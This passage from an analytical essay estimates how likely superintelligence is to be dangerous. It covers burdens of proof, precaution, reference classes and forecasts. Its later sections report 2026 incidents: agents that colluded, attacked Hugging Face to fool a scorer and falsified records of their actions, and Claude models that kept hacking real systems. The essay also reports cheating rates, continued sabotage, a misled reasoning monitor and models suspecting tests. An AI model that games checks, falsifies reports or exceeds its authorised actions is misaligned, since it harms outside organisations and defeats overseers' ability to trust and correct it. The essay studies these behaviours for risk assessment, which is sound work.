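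| US chemicals law of 1976 | The chemical poses no unreasonable risk | Government | Restricting a harmless chemical |
| EU chemicals law of 2007 | Nobody has yet shown that the chemical is safe to use | Manufacturer | Selling a harmful chemical |

Criminal courts guard against punishing the innocent because people think it much worse than letting the guilty go. The English jurist William Blackstone put the ratio at ten to one, which implies that a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. The state also has detectives and laboratories, while an innocent person may be unable to prove where they were on a given night. Beyleveld and Brownsword find a proportionate kind of precautionary reasoning in the criminal standard of proof. The presumption of innocence is a precaution against the power of the state, so people who cite it in favour of AI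 companies are choosing one precaution over another.

Non-inferiority trials are the closest match to the question of AI safety, because they test whether something is not much worse. Suppose the standard antibiotic cures 80 percent of patients, and doctors would accept a new one with fewer side effects if its cure rate is at most 10 percentage points lower. In a trial with 50 patients on each drug, 40 recover on the old one and 39 on the new. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 18 points worse to 14 points better, so the new drug fails the non-inferiority test. With 500 patients on each drug and the same cure rates, the interval runs from about 7 points worse to 3 points better, and the drug passes.

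A manufacturer that only has to avoid finding a significant difference does best to run a small, sloppy trial. If the null hypothesis is that its product is worse, it has a reason to run a large, careful trial instead. Similarly, an AI company has little reason to build powerful tests if it can pass by finding nothing.

American chemicals law shows what can happen without that incentive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Chemical Safety Law That Works for the People* says that the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated chemicals as innocent until proven guilty and left the Environmental Protection Agency to provide the proof. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, by the legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011), reports that the law required no routine risk assessment, so basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in everyday products. The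 agency could not even get asbestos, a known cause of cancer, off the market, partly because it also had to show that it had picked the least burdensome way of dealing with the risk. Congress rewrote the law in 2016, nine years after the European law began requiring manufacturers to supply safety data.

### What decides the choice

Three considerations explain most of these rules. The burden of proof tends to fall on the side whose mistake would do more harm, the side that can more easily produce the evidence, and the side whose mistake nobody could undo. For example, releasing a wrongly convicted prisoner after ten years does not give those years back, and withdrawing thalidomide did not repair the birth defects it had caused.

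Philosophers of science have a general argument for considering potential harm when choosing a null hypothesis. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes it as the argument from inductive risk. People must judge how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that judgment may depend on how serious each kind of error would be. Critics reply that accepting a hypothesis means believing it, and that consequences should not affect belief. This objection has less force in regulation, where a null hypothesis is used to decide what people should do until the evidence comes in, and nobody has to believe it.

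Two of the considerations fairly clearly favour "dangerous" as the null hypothesis for a system approaching superintelligence. First, developers have the models, the computing power and the training records, and outsiders see only what developers let them see, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Second, a catastrophe is irreversible by definition, while people can end a delay, although they can't bring back anyone who died in the meantime for want of a cure. People disagree more about which of the two mistakes would do more harm, and someone who thinks delay would lead to many deaths could reasonably reject that null hypothesis.

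These arguments do not support the same rule for a customer-service chatbot, because people can find and correct its mistakes. They also do not show that danger is probable, because choosing a null hypothesis is different from estimating how likely it is.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has its own version of this dispute. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the Rio principle to AI, arguing that the alarm among experts already meets the Rio threshold and that waiting for conclusive proof may mean acting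 too late. Small island states made a similar argument about climate change in the 1990s, when the evidence was weaker than it is now.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions like Rio's as sensible and almost trivial. He objects to the strong version, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids both. Keeping new drugs off the market protects patients from bad ones but also deprives them of good ones. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water might save anywhere from five to more than a hundred lives a year, but could also make water so expensive that people dig private wells with even more arsenic in them.

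AI raises the same problem. A rule against any step that might lead to human extinction would forbid building superintelligence, but it would also forbid a delay that left people exposed for longer to engineered plagues and nuclear war.

Sachs replies that Sunstein has attacked a caricature of the principle. In Sachs's version, the law presumes that a serious threat should be regulated, and the person creating the risk can overcome that presumption by showing that the risk is acceptable, even if it is not zero. American law already works this way for new drugs, pesticides and nuclear plants, without bringing anything to a halt. Licensing doctors also has risks on both sides, because it keeps out quacks but leaves some places short of doctors, and legislators still manage to decide. Sachs concedes that the principle is not a guide to every risk.

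This answers the charge of paralysis, since a presumption gives people a definite starting point. It doesn't show where the presumption should lie when both choices threaten a catastrophe, which Steel tries to work out. He considers several other defences and finds most of them inadequate. One is to ignore risks below some fixed level of evidence, but a precaution's own side effects may pass that level too. Another, from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, limits the principle to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, people would give up very little by taking the precaution, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, and every alternative might lead to one. Those cases are easy to decide, but the limit excludes the hard ones, where both choices have serious drawbacks.

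Steel's own answer has two conditions. *Consistency* requires that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the first condition. As an example with invented figures, suppose the rule is to avoid any course with at least a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that hurrying to superintelligence carries a 5 percent chance and a two-year delay adds 0.2 percent. Hurrying then breaks the rule and the delay doesn't, so the delay is consistent. If required testing would reduce the 5 percent risk as much as the delay would, at lower cost, efficiency favours testing. A rule against every *conceivable* catastrophe would fail the consistency condition, as Sunstein says.

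The philosopher Martin Peterson also makes a more technical argument that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects three of that argument's premises. But even a coherent rule can be hard to use. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes this point about precautions for AI systems that might be able to suffer. If people can't say with confidence whether a system's probability of sentience is above or below the threshold, they can't be confident that they are applying the rule correctly. In the invented example, someone who puts the danger of hurrying at 0.5 percent would conclude that the rule forbids nothing, so people need some way to estimate that probability before they can use the rule.

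## Set a starting probability without direct evidence

No superintelligence exists yet, so people have tried to estimate *p*, the probability that superintelligence is dangerous, by assigning equal probability to each possible outcome, looking for similar past cases, counting the goals an AI might have, and asking experts. Their estimates range from practically zero to nearly one.

### Dividing belief evenly

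Under the principle of indifference, someone with no evidence for one outcome over another gives them all the same probability. This works well for dice because the six faces are alike in every way that affects the throw, so each gets one sixth. For superintelligence, the two outcomes "benign" and "dangerous" get one half each.

But the same ignorance gives different probabilities depending on how the outcomes are divided. Catastrophe can mean extinction or a permanent loss of control, so the list could be "benign", "extinction" and "loss of control", which makes the probability of danger two thirds. Someone could also ask how many of the world's eight billion or so people will survive. If every number from zero to eight billion is equally likely, the probability of extinction is about one in eight billion. Giving each person an independent 50% chance of survival seems just as impartial,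 but it makes the probability that everyone dies a decimal with more than two billion zeros after the point.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand found the same problem in geometry in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is one third if the chord is drawn between two random points on the circumference, one half if it is set by a random point along a radius, and one quarter if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, finds only two ways out of the contradiction and argues that a leading attempt at one of them fails. Someone who throws straws at a circle can at least study that physical procedure, but nobody has a procedure that produces superintelligences at random.

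The starting probability still depends on the choice of scale if someone spreads weight evenly over possible values of the risk itself. Equal weight on every value between 0 and 100 percent gives an average of 50 percent. Equal weight on each factor of ten between some minimum risk *a* and certainty gives an average of (1 − *a*)/ln(1/*a*), which is 7 percent if the minimum is one in a million and 14 percent if it is one in a thousand. Bostrom's 2026 timing model involves the same kind of choice, since it uses an even spread over seven risk levels.

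So ignorance alone does not support any particular number, large or small.

### Looking for similar cases

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The similar drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who crash is the base rate. Deciding which cases count as similar is hard. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, points out that the right class depends on all the relevant evidence, and that it is unclear how to identify that evidence without already relying on probabilities. Insurers can use millions of records to check whether a driver's age matters more than the car's colour, but there are no records to show whether it matters more that superintelligence is a technology or that it would be more capable than people.

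The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that forecasters can find a class of similar past events for most unusual events. For example, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested grouping a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations or forced changes of currency. But they think human extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past to have such a class. In their view, extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents can provide qualitative insight but not a probability.

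That seems too strict. If a past case offers any insight into the danger, it should make some probabilities more reasonable than others, even if the range stays wide. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the choice of reference class largely determines the estimate, as the record of new technologies shows.

None of the roughly one hundred major inventions in Alexander's count has wiped people out. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a probability. After *n* trials with *k* failures, the chance that the next one fails is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With 100 inventions and no failures, that is 1/102, or about 1 percent. The rule assumes that all failure rates are equally likely at the start, but with a hundred cases that assumption has little effect.

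Restricting the class to inventions that could conceivably have ended civilisation has a much larger effect, because most inventions, such as the zip fastener, could not have. If only five could have, counting nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the same rule gives 1/7, or 14 percent. The lack of such a disaster in the record is also partly guaranteed, because nobody would be alive to examine the record if humans had gone extinct.

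Powerful institutions are another reference class. Grace replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the usual argument that AI is dangerous. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and a large company can do far more than any individual, so the argument implies that corporations will ruin the future. Corporations do cause problems, but few people consider them an existential threat.

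Grace expects the objection that companies are made up of people who can rein them in, or that companies are not clever or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the argument that AI is dangerous must then include those differences. That is fair, and the human staff seem to be the most important difference. A chemical company that decided to poison a continent would need thousands of employees to go along with it, while a superintelligence running factories through software might not need any. So how low a base rate to take from institutions depends on how long AI systems will need people.

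### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect large changes, but over decades, because people have to turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them. They are arguing from a reference class, but about the pace of change rather than the probability of extinction.

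Their case for safety rests on the claim that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. An organisation lets a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts a similar system in charge of a factory. Companies can also audit their systems, limit what they have access to, and install circuit breakers that stop them automatically.

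They argue that competition need not undermine this caution. Waymo, a self-driving car company known for care, did better than Cruise, which deployed more aggressively and lost its licence, and better than Uber's self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. They think AI should be compared with people who use AI, because people have always extended their abilities with tools. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, and if either fails badly, their claim that AI will have only a small advantage over people who use it becomes harder to defend.

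Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put nuclear war in a different category because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether it will happen.

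The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people can set such risks apart and give them lower priority. The asteroid example supports that objection, because a 2 percent chance of impact was a good reason to keep telescopes pointed at YR4, and a continued rise would have been a good reason to prepare to deflect it.

The claim about deployment also has exceptions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Gradual trust also would not protect people from a system that deceived its overseers in early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help solve it, because overseers can look inside a suspect system and put several defences around it. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that controlling AI without aligning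 it does not "even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project disputes this too.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. The 2025 guide argues that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove obstacles in the outside world.

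A reader can accept the whole framework and still end up with a prior well above 1 percent after putting a number on the qualification. Suppose they give a discontinuity a 20 percent chance, and put the danger at 30 percent if one happens and at the 1 percent for ordinary inventions if not. Their prior is then 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 1, or nearly 7 percent.

### When the strong meet the weak

Bostrom's fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl as their servant suggests a third reference class: past meetings between stronger and weaker species or groups. Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* that most of these meetings have not ended badly for the weaker side, though people often assume they have. He sorts the peaceful outcomes into three kinds.

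One reason species coexist is mutual benefit. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander close to their young, and the wolves hunt rodents instead of the young. The leading explanation is that the monkeys make the rodents easier to catch and the wolves keep other predators away. Another reason is avoidance. People could probably destroy most of the world's jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. The most common reason is indifference, which is how people treat plankton.

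Brennan-Marquez imagines learned bees in 10,000 BC warning that humans may one day wipe them out. The bees would have been right that there was a risk but would have overestimated it, because people turned out to need bees for pollination.

He also argues that this pattern might continue because the weaker side adapts and retaliates, so destroying it often gets harder the longer the attempt goes on. Criminal gangs and large companies therefore tend to divide a market or find a new one instead of trying to destroy each other. He accepts that AI might be far more capable than people, but argues that this would make it easier to avoid people as well as to destroy them. For example, an AI short of electricity might invent a better source and leave the power stations alone.

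The weak point is the comparison of downsides, because retaliation deters an attacker only if the weaker side can still do serious damage, and that becomes less likely as the gap in ability grows. Brennan-Marquez agrees that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest plants and animals whose habitat people wanted for something else.

His idea of a good outcome is also broader than the one used here. He includes a future in which AI keeps people much as people keep Bengal cats, which no longer have to hunt for food. Here, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, so even a comfortable life of that kind would be one, and some of his peaceful endings count as evidence of danger.

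The base rate from his examples also depends on which species are counted. He notes that the ocean species people avoid or ignore far outnumber the mammals they have had much to do with. Adding more kinds of plankton lowers the base rate, just as adding more outcomes changed the answer under the principle of indifference. Counting only large animals that competed with people for land would raise it sharply.

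*Precedents for the Unprecedented* has the opposite bias. It collects historical analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence to show that fears about it "track recurring failure modes in our world". A list of disasters shows that they can happen, but not how often. To measure the rate, a researcher would have to choose cases by a fixed rule, such as including every recorded first contact between societies with very unequal weapons, before looking at how each ended. Without such a study, any base rate from a few percent to well over half is defensible for this class.

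### Counting possible goals

According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could be equally good at curing cancer or covering the planet with paperclips, and could want to do either. The thesis is a reply to the view that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right and then do it. But it only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so we can't get a probability for any of them from the thesis alone.

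The counting argument tries to set a probability without direct evidence. If most possible goals are bad for people, a superintelligence will probably have a bad one. Grace explains that so many goals might be bad because a system that single-mindedly maximises anything can use almost any resource. She imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but they will fight if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

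In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training shapes a system's behaviour without giving its makers control over what it ends up wanting. They do not claim that developers choose goals at random. Their main comparison is with evolution, which favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might come to want something that accompanied helpfulness in training but has little to do with it elsewhere.

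Carlsmith made a more cautious version of the argument in a 2023 report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training. Many different goals would give a capable system a reason to do this, because behaving well would help it gain power later. He thought the possibility deserved substantial weight unless there was a specific reason to expect training to avoid all those goals. He put the probability at roughly 25 percent for advanced systems trained by standard methods.

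Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that this kind of counting fails in a case anyone can check. A large neural network could fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would give nonsense on new examples. Someone who counted them would expect trained networks to almost never work on new examples, yet they usually do. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so the number of bad solutions is a poor guide to how likely training is to produce one.

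The probability that a system is dangerous depends on how likely training is to produce each possible goal, as well as on how many of those goals are dangerous. Suppose 1,000 possible goals fit everything a system did in training, and 990 of them are dangerous. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the probability of danger is 99 percent. If each of the 10 harmless goals is 1,000 times as likely as each dangerous one, the harmless goals have a combined weight of 10,000 against 990 for the dangerous ones, and the probability of danger falls to 9 percent.

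Belrose and Pope are therefore right that counting alone cannot justify a probability near one. But their reply does not show that training favours harmless goals. A network that recognises new photographs of cats is doing the same kind of task it trained on, while a superintelligence with a real chance to seize power would be in a situation that its training could not safely reproduce. Whether good behaviour carries over to such a situation is an empirical question about actual systems.

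Grace doubts other parts of the counting argument. People's values differ, so "human values" covers a range, and an AI whose values are slightly off target may still fall within it. Many useful systems may not maximise anything. An AI could help run Walmart for profit without looking for ways to conquer the world for the company. And even if world domination would serve an AI's goal, it may not be worth attempting. Grace says that taking over the universe would help her find romance if it took no effort, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that the idea is laughable. Takeover would presumably be easier for a superintelligence, but the argument works only if it is easy enough to be the best plan. She concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

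### Asking the experts

AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5 percent. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. The difference suggests that many respondents gave rough impressions rather than calculated estimates.

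A more elaborate exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, and 80 experts on various risks. The Forecasting Research Institute had them debate for months and try to change each other's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report the probabilities they gave for human extinction from AI by 2100:

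| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38 percent | 1 percent |

Each of these forecasts combines the probabilities that somebody builds superintelligence, that the system is dangerous, and that the danger ends in catastrophe, while *p* is only the second of these. Suppose superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and a dangerous one has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, midway between the figures invented earlier for slow and rushed development. Dividing each forecast by 0.9 × 0.4 then gives a *p* of about 14 percent for the surveyed researchers, 8 percent for the tournament's AI experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters. The two tournament values of *p* should be somewhat higher, because the tournament's forecasts leave out cases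 where people lose control but survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to think such forecasts are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so forecasters have reason to round tiny probabilities up. But researchers whose careers depend on building AI have reasons not to think of it as deadly, which would push their forecasts down.

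They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions cannot show who is right about very rare events. By their calculation, it could take about a hundred million forecasts to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 percent, even for events that are far less likely, because few of the forecasts in their example concern rare events. If a forecaster gave 300 independent events a 1 percent chance each and none of them happened, that would be good evidence of exaggeration. But it would only show that the forecaster exaggerates the chance of that kind of event, and nobody has a record of forecasting superintelligence.

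The Forecasting Research Institute then had 11 sceptics and 11 worriers discuss AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 to find out why they disagreed. The worriers' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1 percent. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. Their median probabilities of a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years were much closer, at 40 percent for the worriers and 30 percent for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement came from broader views of the world, such as how quickly societies change.

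Koçak and colleagues found something similar in podcast interviews. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, agree on what today's AI can do and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. That is encouraging, because evidence can bear on both questions.

Some of the forecasters' shorter-term predictions can now be checked. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of about 10 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts about 25 percent.

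These misses are a good reason to expect superintelligence sooner than the forecasters did, but a weaker reason to think it more dangerous. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 percent by giving superintelligence a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2100. Raising that chance to 90 percent triples the forecast to 1.1 percent without changing *p*.

Being good at predicting technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects, either. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, described how AI might develop up to 2026. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, his technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has acknowledged. Expert opinion therefore deserves some weight, mainly as a check on a starting probability reached by other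 means.

### Combining the reference classes

Someone who can't decide which reference class is right doesn't have to pick one. They can give each class a weight, representing how likely it is to be the best guide, and average the base rates. If the weights *w* add up to 1 and the base rates are *b*, then

*p* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + *w*₃*b*₃.

Suppose the base rate of catastrophe is 1 percent for new technologies (the estimate from Laplace's rule), 5 percent for powerful institutions, and 40 percent for meetings between unequal powers. The last two figures are invented, since nobody has measured them. Weighting the three rates at 50, 30 and 20 percent gives a prior of 0.5 + 1.5 + 8 = 10 percent. Four-fifths of that prior comes from the rate for unequal powers, although it has only a fifth of the weight.

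The table shows what happens with other weights, and with other base rates for unequal powers.

| Weights for technologies, institutions and unequal powers | Prior if the last base rate is 10 percent | If it is 40 percent | If it is 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 10 and 10 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent | 9 percent |
| 50, 30 and 20 percent | 4 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| One third each | 5 percent | 15 percent | 29 percent |
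| 20, 20 and 60 percent | 7 percent | 25 percent | 49 percent |

The priors in the table range from 2 to 49 percent, and none of the choices behind them is absurd. In the earlier comparison of a 12-month and a 24-month path, the slow path was safer only if *p* was above about 53 percent when state risk was high, or above about 6 percent when state risk was a tenth as high. All twelve priors are below 53 percent, and eight are above 6 percent. So for someone who accepts the example's other assumptions, the size of the state risk may matter more than the exact prior.

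An average can hide how divided the underlying beliefs are. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates, estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In the mixture that gives 10 percent, 80 percent of the weight is on classes with a base rate of 5 percent or less, so the danger is probably much lower than the average. The average is still the right figure for a single decision. If a family's boiler is probably sound but has a one in five chance of being a type that explodes 40 percent of the time, the family faces at least an 8 percent chance of an explosion.

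Superintelligence may also resemble none of the three classes. Anyone who thinks so can add a fourth but has to choose its base rate, perhaps from the counting argument or from expert opinion.

Whichever classes a forecaster uses, their weights should not depend on evidence the forecaster will use later to update the prior. If someone gives more weight to unequal powers because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, then updating the prior on that attack would count it twice.

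## Update on what existing AI systems do

People have tested many AI systems weaker than superintelligence, and in 2026 some of those systems attacked real organisations. A finding about them should move a prior by an amount that depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the finding is if superintelligence would be dangerous than if it would be benign.

Suppose someone's prior is 20 percent. In 100 imaginary worlds that fit everything this person knows so far, superintelligence would be dangerous in 20 and benign in 80. A certain finding turns up in 60 percent of the dangerous worlds and 20 percent of the benign ones, so its likelihood ratio is 3. It therefore turns up in 12 dangerous worlds and 16 benign ones, and anyone who observes it should put the probability of danger at 12 out of 28, or about 43 percent. For any prior *p* and ratio *L*, the new probability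 is

*pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*).

A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. For example, a ratio of one third lowers a probability of 20 percent to about 8 percent.

An alarming finding can still have a likelihood ratio of 1. If early AI agents are equally likely to wreck a company's database whether or not superintelligence turns out benign, then a wrecked database is no evidence about which will happen. Since a benign system can still have faults, evidence about whether developers notice and repair them matters as much as evidence about the faults.

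### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though agents recognised that it was outside their assignment. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would check them. About 7 percent of the records METR examined contained small falsifications.

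Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, reported in a summary with the same title (2026) that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst examples, an agent proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description.

These findings are better evidence for a danger from superintelligence that pursues its tasks recklessly than for a danger from superintelligence that secretly wants something else. Agents that attack outsiders for the sake of a test score are a natural early sign of recklessness. If AI systems had secret aims, the investigators should have seen signs of them, but they mostly saw agents trying to pass a test. The more capable swarm that Amodei fears would be dangerous even if it were only reckless.

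There are also reasons to expect such an incident even if superintelligence would be benign. The agents were doing a hacking test, and many could not succeed honestly. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company did not intend to release. Aircraft makers also find terrible faults in prototypes that never carry passengers. But another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, and OpenAI's safeguards failed to prevent an attack that lasted for days. If an incident like this had, at a guess, a 50 percent chance of happening by now in a dangerous world and a 25 percent chance in a benign one, the likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a 20 percent prior probability of a dangerous world to 33 percent.

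The evidence about motives is also less certain than the counts of agents and messages. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, studied about a week of activity, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It revised that view after further experiments. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, from various points in the record and gave it clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more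 readily but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The model became much less likely to go ahead when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic found no cooperation between agents, no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

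The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar experience when it tested models with internet access and some safety filters off. Its *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned actions by the models against real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models in similar ways and were running similar tests, so once one company has had such an incident, another at the second company is less surprising in either kind of world. Multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each incident, as if they were unrelated, would therefore be a mistake. Two independent findings, each with a ratio of 3, would raise a 20 percent prior to 69 percent. If the first has a ratio of 3 but the second has a ratio of only 1.2 after allowing for the first, the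 two raise the prior to 47 percent.

### Whether developers can repair the fault

After the incidents, Anthropic simulated the task Mythos 5 had been doing and tested several models on it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. A drop this large is more likely if ordinary engineering can correct recklessness, so it is evidence that a superintelligence would be benign. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the training had not covered.

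But thirty percent is still high, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Its pre-release checks had not revealed faults this severe. It also tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness. This monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled it into concluding that nothing was real. Other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. If overseeing superintelligence requires monitors that no argument can mislead, the first monitor's failure matters more than the fall in the rate.

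### Rates of cheating and sabotage

Incidents attract attention because something went wrong, so they are a biased sample of what AI systems do. Tests that count both good and bad behaviour correct for this bias. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

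OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that these are the companies' newest models. Cheating therefore need not increase as models improve, and a developer's choices seem to affect it greatly. This favours "benign", but only slightly, because the world also has to deal with models from the developers with the highest rates.

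Instructions also reduce cheating, but do not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 results. The models cheated 33 percent of the time without any warning, and 8.5 percent of the time when given a list of forbidden behaviour and threatened with automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when given a warning.

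InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. This link makes a model's cheating rate on small tasks, whether high or low, stronger evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

AISI tested whether models sabotage safety research when they work as programming assistants. None of the models it tested did so unprompted. When AISI placed models in the middle of sabotage that was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. If superintelligence would secretly work against people, some unprompted sabotage should appear sooner or later, so its absence is evidence for "benign", provided that the models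 would have shown it in a test.

### When a model suspects a test

That condition is getting harder to meet. In testing that AISI described in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

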